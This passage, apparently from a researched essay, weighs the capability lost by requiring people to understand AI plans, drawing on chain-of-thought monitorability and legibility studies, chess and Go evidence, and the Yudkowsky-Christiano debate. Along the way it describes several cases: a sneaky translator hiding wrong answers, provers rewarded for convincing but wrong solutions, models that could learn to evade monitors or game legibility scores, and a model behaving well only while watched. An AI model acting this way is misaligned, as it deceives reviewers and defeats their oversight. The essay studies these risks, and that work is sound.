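Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, and one of their examples shows why such a test is needed. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After the last round of training, the translator calculates that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the correct answer, 168, without writing the step that adds the first day's 42. The sneaky translator writes the same calculation and answers 126. The two solutions differ only in their final answers, and neither includes the addition that would show which is right. Most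 readers can do that addition themselves, but the city's engineers might be unable to fill in a missing step in an explanation of the relay table.

The translation also may not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. They instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but their measure doesn't cover whether it does. The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator then has to present a wrong answer clearly.

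A translation can satisfy the comprehension requirement if its argument is sound, because reviewers don't need to know how the planner found its plan. For a maths problem, any valid proof will do. But a translator for the relay table could keep every setting and give a wrong reason for it. Engineers who believed that reason could mispredict what the relays would do in a new kind of failure, so the city would still need its prediction tests.

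### Reasoning in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct answers and a required format, without constraining how it reasoned. The model's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. In a test on a smaller model, maths results were about the same with the reward, and coding results were slightly worse.

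This is a small loss in performance, but it makes the reasoning only a little more legible, since reasoning can be entirely in English and still make no sense. The effect also varies by task. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that forcing another model to respond only in Chinese to Chinese prompts lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems by 5.6 percentage points, but improved its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance exam.

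*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that models mix languages more as problems get harder, so a ban on mixing could hurt performance most on hard problems, where people most need a model's help. A partial ban may be better. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) finds that reasoning only in Korean clearly lowers accuracy, while reasoning in English with key terms left in Korean usually works better than using either language alone.

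### Smaller models that reason for longer

People may also want to know whether a model is cheating or relying on something it shouldn't. Whether they can tell depends on the model's monitorability, how well a monitor can predict or detect its behaviour from its chain of thought and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, researchers add something to a problem, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that it changed the model's answer. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

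OpenAI also trained a series of models with up to a hundredfold difference in initial training compute, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of ability in science, maths and programming. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

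The drawback is the extra computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. If the small model needs a tenth as much computing per word but has to write 30 times as many words to match the large one, it uses three times as much computing in total. With that much computing, the large model could write three times as many words as before and would probably do slightly better than the small one. OpenAI counts this lost capability as part of the tax and describes the trade as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability".

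The city could easily justify paying more for computing if it helped prevent a dangerous mistake, but longer waits for an answer might be harder to justify, especially during a storm. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time. OpenAI also trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between them, and it measured ability on tasks similar to those in training.

Monitorability may be improvable without changing the model's size. OpenAI found that monitors did better when they could ask a model follow-up questions about its answer and read its reasoning about those questions. This takes extra computing only when someone wants a closer look. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training meant to improve monitorability without substantially reducing ability. The training leaves out direct feedback from a monitor, which could teach the model to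 evade that monitor.

### How readable is the reasoning?

Developers need to measure legibility to know what they gain from these trade-offs. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have an AI model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the chain contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer.

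For example, suppose someone asks in English for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A chain of thought that gives only the last step (the square root of 25 is 5) scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. A complete explanation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues scored five models on difficult science, maths and reasoning problems, counting only correct answers. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

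| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores suggest that the models' reasoning was already readable without any further loss of capability. But the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be able to follow steps that many people couldn't. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage score depends on what the judge understands. They also didn't test models that were trying to hide their reasoning, and they advise against using the scores as a training reward because models could learn to game them.

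In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. They show a small model the first part of a larger model's chain of thought and ask it to finish the problem. They repeat this with longer and longer parts, then score the larger model by the small model's average accuracy. A chain that skips steps tends to score badly because the small model can't fill them in.

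One study collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate, answering 81% of questions correctly, but it ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped weaker models, even though Emmons and colleagues gave it a near-perfect legibility score. Reasoning that a strong model finds clear can therefore be of little use to a weaker one.

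Across the 12 models, more accurate ones tended to help weaker readers less, with a correlation of −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions. Both were right 70% of the time, among the highest accuracies, and they came first and third for helping weaker readers. Both also wrote long chains of thought, which took extra computing and reading time. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid the trade-off by training models for legibility as well as correctness.

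They also had small models check whether chains of thought were correct. On maths problems, the chains that had helped small models finish a problem were also easier for them to check. The checker's score combines the share of wrong chains it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. When the larger models had made the errors themselves, the checker scored 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and only 0.47 on GPT-OSS 120B's.

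On graduate-level science, this advantage disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. They think the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts, however clearly the larger models set out their steps. Similarly, an engineer could check every calculation in a report on the relay table and still not know whether the report is right about how a new kind of inverter behaves. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, who might find different chains helpful.

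### From maths problems to plans

Some of these drawbacks are already small. Rewarding DeepSeek's model for using one language lowered its performance only slightly, and Kim and Lee's translator cut the measured legibility tax to almost nothing. Longer reasoning should also become less expensive to compute, but human review may not get cheaper. A reviewer who must read eight times as many words may need eight days instead of one.

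But the legibility tax is only part of the capability lost by approving only plans that people understand. Every grade-school maths problem has a solution that most adults can follow, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how much capability models lose by writing clearly, not how much they lose by giving up a solution nobody can understand. If the relay table works because thousands of settings interact, there may be no short explanation for a translator to write. The city would then lose the whole benefit of the table, even if the planner explained all its other plans perfectly.

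Prover-verifier games also rely on known answers to decide which solutions to reward. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded provers only for convincing the verifier, the provers could learn to write convincing solutions that were right less than 20% of the time. The city has no answer key for its grid. It could use the simulator instead, but if the simulator wrongly showed the relays cutting off a fallen line, training would reward a clear and convincing case for a dangerous plan.

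A maths problem also requires only one answer, and a reader who has checked the solution has nothing else to check. But to approve the relay table, the engineers would also need to know its side effects, and an argument that it reduces blackouts could be clear and correct without mentioning them.

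## How much is lost where machines already outperform people?

Chess is the easiest field in which to measure how far machines have pulled ahead, because every game ends with a score. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should average

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw ½. Someone 400 points behind should therefore score one point in every 11 games.

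Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human chess player, had a rating of 2823 according to ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026). The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists three ratings for the program Stockfish 18, depending on how much computing time it has.

| Stockfish's thinking time | Rating | Lead over Carlsen | Carlsen's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3553 | 730 | 1.5 |
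| Long | 3627 | 804 | 1.0 |
| Very long | 3665 | 842 | 0.8 |

The comparison is rough because chess programs, or engines, earn these ratings by playing one another, and ratings from different pools of games can differ a lot. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another. But even if its 804-point lead over Carlsen were 200 points smaller, he could expect to score only about three points in 100 games.

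Handicap games avoid the problem because the engine and the person play each other. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, trained a version to play without one of its knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a 280-point lead for the engine, despite starting without a knight. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had lost more games than it won against grandmasters with the same handicap.

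In chess, the comprehension requirement could reduce playing strength by at most roughly the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen. A grandmaster who reviewed an engine's moves would approve many she could never have found, and would play her own only when she didn't understand the engine's. If that happened with one move in 20, she would replace two moves in an average game of 40. Whether two replacements matter depends on the position, but small errors add up quickly against a strong engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that some people started with an extra rook, played with a measured accuracy of 90% to 92%, and still lost.

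### Teams of people and engines

Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, hoped that people and engines would play best together. In 1998 he and Veselin Topalov both consulted chess software in a match that they drew 3–3. In 2005 several grandmasters entered a tournament open to any mix of people and machines, but two amateurs won it. They were expert with chess software but far from expert at chess. By 2017 an engine playing alone could win such a tournament, with the best human-engine team in third place.

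Correspondence chess gives players days to consider each move and allows them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

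One of Edwards's earlier games also shows what a person could once add. The engines of the time rated castling highest because it left White a pawn ahead, although Black could then set up a blockade and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and won an endgame too distant for the engines to evaluate. This is a small case of the optimizer's curse, since the engines had scored their top move too highly and a person who understood the position could correct the error. Newer engines, which use neural networks, make fewer such mistakes. Edwards thinks people's main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He tried it in the championship, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules would have made the game a draw before it worked.

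Correspondence chess players can send an engine's moves without understanding them. A player who insisted on understanding every move would now have few engine errors to catch, and would risk losing whenever the only move that held the draw was one she couldn't explain.

### What human vetoes cost

Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people received advice from an AI system. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone.

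In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the losses are largely the cost of giving people the last word. One set of experiments used the same procedure for different tasks, with an equally accurate AI system in these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

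Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. The people judging hotel reviews didn't know when to do this. The AI alone outperformed them by 18 percentage points, and their overrides lost 4 of those points.

Requiring comprehension could reduce accuracy by more than that, because participants in these experiments could accept advice they didn't understand. Suppose they had to replace every verdict they didn't understand with their own, and that the AI and the people were each as accurate on those reviews as on the rest. If they understood half the verdicts, their accuracy would be 64%. They would have to understand 78% of them to get back to 69%, which is a lot to expect of people who do little better than chance on their own.

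More recent studies of generative AI follow the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find, read and combine 420 papers, nearly all of which were not in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. This figure comes from the 171 results that included a test of the AI by itself, and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work.

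The two reviews differ on explanations, which matter most for the comprehension requirement. In the 2024 review, explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more over their unaided performance when the AI explained its advice. This is only a correlation, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Combinations of people and AI also did better when they handled separate parts of a task. The city could divide the work similarly, with its engineers deciding which districts must keep their power and the planner choosing the relay settings, but the requirement rules this out unless the engineers also understand the settings.

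All these figures are averages on tasks where one mistake does little harm. A veto that prevents a disaster once in a thousand decisions would hardly change them, even if that one decision mattered more than all the others. The experiments also use questions with known answers, unlike the decisions judges and managers face when they override algorithms at work. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and the judge orders detention, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. The judge may also know something the algorithm doesn't. An override that looks wrong in the data may therefore have been a good decision, so it is hard to establish how much was lost by overriding the algorithm.

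### Designs that work for unknown reasons

Engineers already use some designs that they can't fully explain. Many come from a method called inverse design, in which engineers specify the behaviour they want and a search program tries candidate designs until a neural network predicts that one will come close. The network is much faster than an ordinary simulation, so the program can try far more candidates. Engineers get a layout and a prediction of how it will behave, but no explanation of why each part has the shape it does.

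*Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes this process for metasurfaces, thin patterned sheets that control radio waves. The researchers aimed to beat the best published performance with three kinds of sheet, then built and tested all three. One, a filter that passes some frequencies and blocks others, had a bandwidth of 54%, so the band it lets through is about half as wide as its central frequency. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has used AI to design wireless chips that work even though people can't fully explain them. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn and colleagues (2023) applied computer-aided design to the instruments that measure tiny ripples in space.

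A strict comprehension requirement would forbid people to build such a device until they understood it, and in the meantime they would lose its whole advantage over the best conventional design. The requirement would also prevent little harm. An engineer can test a filter on a bench at every frequency it will handle, and if it fails there, she has lost only the price of one sheet. The physics of lasers and mirrors is well known, so physicists can calculate how sensitive a strange detector would be before they know why it is so sensitive. They can then study the design at leisure. If they find the reason, the design is no longer opaque, and they have lost only the time and work it took to understand it.

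Like these designs, the city's relay table has no stated reasons, but it would operate in a much less predictable environment. Bench tests can't cover every combination of storm, fallen tree and ageing cable.

### Could a checkable plan prevent a catastrophe?

Yudkowsky believes that AI systems restricted to plans people fully understand couldn't do the most important task, which is to stop some later AI system from destroying humanity. He calls an action powerful enough to do this a pivotal act. *AGI Ruin* argues that if people already knew of such an act, they could carry it out now, so any plan for one must rely on something the AI system has worked out and people haven't. People then can't use their own knowledge to predict all the plan's results. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI system whose plans people can fully predict must be much weaker than they are in the relevant field. He concludes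 that there is no plan that people could check and then, only after checking it, use to save the world. Soares agrees that people couldn't evaluate such a plan, and his example of the protein factory's DNA is meant to show why.

The weak step in Yudkowsky's argument is the inference that people can't judge a plan if it relies on something they don't know. A plan may rely on a fact that is new to its reviewers but that they can learn and test once someone points it out. Yudkowsky also requires reviewers to predict every effect of a plan, but to approve or reject it they need to know only the effects that could change their decision. This second objection is weaker when a mistake could kill everyone, because a great many effects could then change the decision.

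In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every area of research and development. He also rejects the search for a single pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous other systems are. Many such contributions, each small enough to check, could add up to safety without any one being decisive. Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

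One reader made a similar point to Soares, arguing that if an AI system wrote the alignment textbook of the future, a group of able people could spend months looking for loopholes and become confident that the method worked. Another reader answered that people might not be able to tell the real textbook from a clever fake. A third thought that reviewers can reliably judge some kinds of plan but only believe they can judge others. That suggests accepting only plans of the first kind, but reviewers would need some way other than their own confidence to recognise them.

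*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* uses the term "AI defense system" for a defence against hostile AI, rather than describing a single act, and leaves the system's form open. This doesn't settle how capable the AI must be, but the defence would still need an aligned AI capable enough to run it. If the defence had to respond faster than people can review its actions, they could approve its rules in advance but not each action.

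In mathematics, AI's research results of 2026 support Christiano, because checking a proof has turned out to be easier than discovering it. A computer may take only minutes to check a proof that nobody could find for decades. But checking is also easier than understanding, so people can publish such a proof without understanding it, which is why STOC now asks authors for videos. A rule that required understanding would delay some correct results until somebody understood them.

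These results don't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because it concerns plans that affect the world, and a proof has no side effects for reviewers to miss. Alignment research falls between these two cases. Researchers can test a new training method on today's models, but not yet on a much more capable model, which might behave well only while people are watching. Christiano himself warns that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not expose a bad method in time.

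Checking can also be harder than producing. Almost anyone can write a fake hotel review, yet the people in the experiment could hardly tell the fakes from the real ones. If a planner is trying to deceive its reviewers, making a plan look right can be much easier than finding out that it is wrong. Christiano's rule of thumb comes from research by people who mostly wanted their ideas to work, so it is a good guide to how much capability the requirement would sacrifice with an honest planner, but a poor one if the planner might be hostile.

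### Faster search or unfamiliar ideas?

The amount of capability lost to the requirement depends largely on why the machine is better. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to know many things about the world that people don't. Christiano thinks it is at least as plausible that they will know roughly what people know, or even understand less, and be better because they are faster.

Chess offers some evidence for both. At the Jerusalem tournament, Leela played five games without either of its knights and finished with an even score, for a performance rating of only 1743, about the level of a club player. Yet Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) offers a prize for beating the engine under the same handicap at three minutes a game, and its author expects that only a player rated about 2700 could win it. Five games are too few to be sure, but the difference suggests that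 people lose much of their strength when they have little time to think. If an engine's lead comes from speed, it would lose some of that lead to a reviewer who takes more time.

Lichess's *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that, in an older match, the grandmaster took only 4 points out of 44 from an early version of the Leela engine. Leela moved so fast that, by Lichess's estimate, searching for a quarter of a second would have prevented one of its blunders. With so little time to search, it must have owed most of its 400-point rating lead to what its network had learned about positions.

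If the city's AI planner outperforms the city's engineers only because it tries more options, the engineers can often understand the winning option once they see it. They might need three years to find a good place for a battery but only a month to check the planner's choice, so requiring them to understand the plan would add a month of delay and a month of work. If the planner relies on a concept the engineers lack, they must learn the concept first, and if they can't, the city can't use the plan.

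Search can also produce results with no general idea behind them. Chess tablebases record the outcome of every position with up to seven pieces. Computers compiled them by working through all the positions, so a player can look up a winning move but not a reason for it. The relay table may be similar. To find out, the city could run the planner with a thousandth of its usual computing time and compare the new table with the original. If the new table is nearly as good, the planner has probably learned something about grids that engineers might be able to learn from it. If most of the benefit disappears, the original table may work because of thousands of small interactions, and the engineers may have nothing to learn from it.

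## Can people be taught what the machine knows?

Engineers who learn the ideas behind a plan may be able to approve it instead of rejecting it, so teaching can reduce the capability lost to the restriction. In the earlier example, the planner's best plan would prevent $2 million more blackout damage than the best plan the engineers understand. Suppose lessons on the better plan cost $400,000, including the delay. Even with a one-in-four chance of working, they would prevent $500,000 in damage on average, which is more than they cost. Engineers can also use what they learn when they review later plans.

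Much of the evidence on whether such lessons work comes from board games, where machines play far better than people and a player's improvement is easy to check.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program's network contains many of the concepts human players use, although it was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

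Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations of the game, and its network represents each position as thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with some that it rejected. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, for which

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's numbers for a position in the preferred and the rejected continuation, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Many lists of weights would do, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. The result is a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation that may stand for something its preferred moves bring about, such as more active pieces. If the preferred moves instead prevent something, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced concepts,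 the researchers used only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move.

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they tested whether another AI could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

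The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's internal values for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates. A concept that passes is unusual in human play, although some players may know it.

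### Four grandmasters

The researchers taught the remaining concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts.

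Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, give the scores:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The last gain should be 9 points if the final score was 7 out of 15. Together, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards.

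One concept combined improving one's own pieces with provoking small weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and still come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

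Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of these puzzles before the lesson, but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster rejected the right move, advancing a pawn on the side of the board, because Black could then try to hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero would have kept advancing to break up Black's pawns. Schut and colleagues concluded that the grandmaster had not learned the concept and might have needed more examples.

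Only four people took part, so luck may explain part of the improvement. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they describe the study as a proof of concept.

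The study also had no control group. Since the puzzles before and after the lessons were different, the later ones may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for surprising moves, though players at this level already do that. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the AI student did, could have shown whether the particular concepts mattered.

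Grandmasters were scored on whether they chose AlphaZero's moves, so one who found a different but equally good move got no credit. Some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. A player could also score well by learning AlphaZero's patterns of play without understanding why they work. That does little harm in chess, because those patterns are usually good. But if engineers learned to match the relay planner's choices, they could also learn its mistakes, such as leaving a fallen line live.

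### Move 37 and human Go

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players then considered too far in at that stage. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind (2026) recounts that commentators first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as unlikely and helped him win that game.

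In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move they made and after KataGo's choice. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move has a quality of 97.

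A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made it different from every earlier game in the records. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty also rose. Before then, moves that led to a new sequence of play were 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, because these moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. These are gains per move, and the study covered roughly the first 30 moves each player made in a game. An extra 0.6 points on each of 30 moves would add roughly 18 points to a player's chance of beating an opponent who had not improved.

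Some of the improvement came from imitation. *PGD* (2022), which analyses a large collection of professional games, finds that players' moves matched AI choices much more often after 2016 in the first 50 moves, but only slightly more often later, when copying is harder. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for improvement where memory could not help. They found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the AI's best line. It rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, even though 99% of openings no longer match any recorded sequence by move 21. Professionals had evidently learned something they could apply in new positions.

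Professional Go players may even have learned to handle more complicated positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly control of one part of the board depends on control of the others. Since AI arrived, professionals have kept the parts more interdependent, closer to how they are in games between engines. This is mildly encouraging for the relay table, whose settings may also depend on one another, but Go players had years of practice with the programs and quickly learned the result of every game.

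Reviewers also need more than the ability to play better. A professional may choose a good move by feel, but a reviewer must explain why each step of a plan is there and what would make it fail. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write that people still don't understand the general concept behind move 37, nine years after AlphaGo played it.

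### Putting a discovery into words

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people could use a machine's strategy and whether they could state it. In their game, 1,155 people earned points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, while one who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650.

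The researchers put people into groups of five generations, and each generation after the first learned by watching a player from the one before. In the 15 groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy. In another 15 groups, the first generation included three machine players that had found the strategy in training. In nine of these groups, people in every later generation used it on networks they had never seen. The other six groups learned the strategy but later lost it.

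In each later generation of the groups that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of people wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, while almost nobody in the other groups did. Many had therefore learned a rule they could state, but this rule fits in one sentence, and learners could see from the scores that it worked. In pilot experiments, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of actions, and a table of several thousand relay settings is more like those strategies than like the one-sentence rule.

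Scientists face the same problem with AI's discoveries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses the computer scientist Donald Michie's three levels of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it sees more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches it to people so well that they do measurably better than they could on their own. The relay table is explicit, but the engineers learn nothing from it, so they need an ultra-strong planner to meet the comprehension requirement.

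Explicit results can still be a good start. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch system had a language model write many short programs and kept those that scored best. One program built a larger cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. The researchers could learn from the output because it was a readable program instead of a bare list of points. They noticed a symmetry in a program for a related problem, and found a better solution by searching only for solutions with that symmetry. By contrast, Brinkmann and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperforms people, but people have not yet gained new intuitions from it.

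### Models as teachers

AlphaZero could only show the grandmasters its moves, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now justify their actions in English. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach people a concept by giving examples and writing quizzes to find the gaps in their understanding. The people then take a prediction test on new cases. For the relay table, the planner could show an engineer pairs of faults that look alike but need different settings, and concentrate on the kinds she gets wrong.

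A machine and the people learning from it may need new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that a short name makes an unfamiliar concept easier to discuss and combine with others. Someone without the word "house" could describe one at length each time, but would struggle to talk about houseboats. A useful word also leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations. The researchers acknowledge that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it.

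Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma, a small language model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until using the word in a request produced a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence. Then they asked Gemma what the word meant. To check its description, they replaced the new word with the description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way.

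Across seven concepts, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour on average, and Gemma's longer descriptions produced 83%. One word made Gemma use "like" as often as intended, but its description produced only 32% of that change.

A description can also work on machines but mean nothing to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". If a planner explained its relay settings in such terms, another AI might use the explanation correctly while the engineers misunderstood it, so the city would have to test the explanation on the engineers.

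The researchers also already knew most of the concepts in this experiment and had chosen them. Flattery and short answers are much easier to describe than a concept people have no word for.

### When teaching falls short

Some concepts may have no short description. Schut and colleagues found it hard to label AlphaZero's concepts without oversimplifying them. They could not say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common, even for the one a grandmaster seemed to learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, in another strong chess network. They could detect these with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but typically with only 50% to 65% in the deep layers that lead to its choice of move. They infer that the network's later processing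 departs from human thinking, but the deep layers may instead be dropping information the network no longer needs.

People also need to know almost enough already to understand what they are being taught. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because AlphaZero's concepts might lie just beyond what such players already know. A club player given the same puzzles might learn nothing without years of preparation. Few cities employ power engineers of comparable skill, and the engineers who do learn an AI planner's ideas will eventually leave. Six of Brinkmann's groups lost a one-sentence strategy within a few generations, so the city would have to keep teaching and testing new staff.

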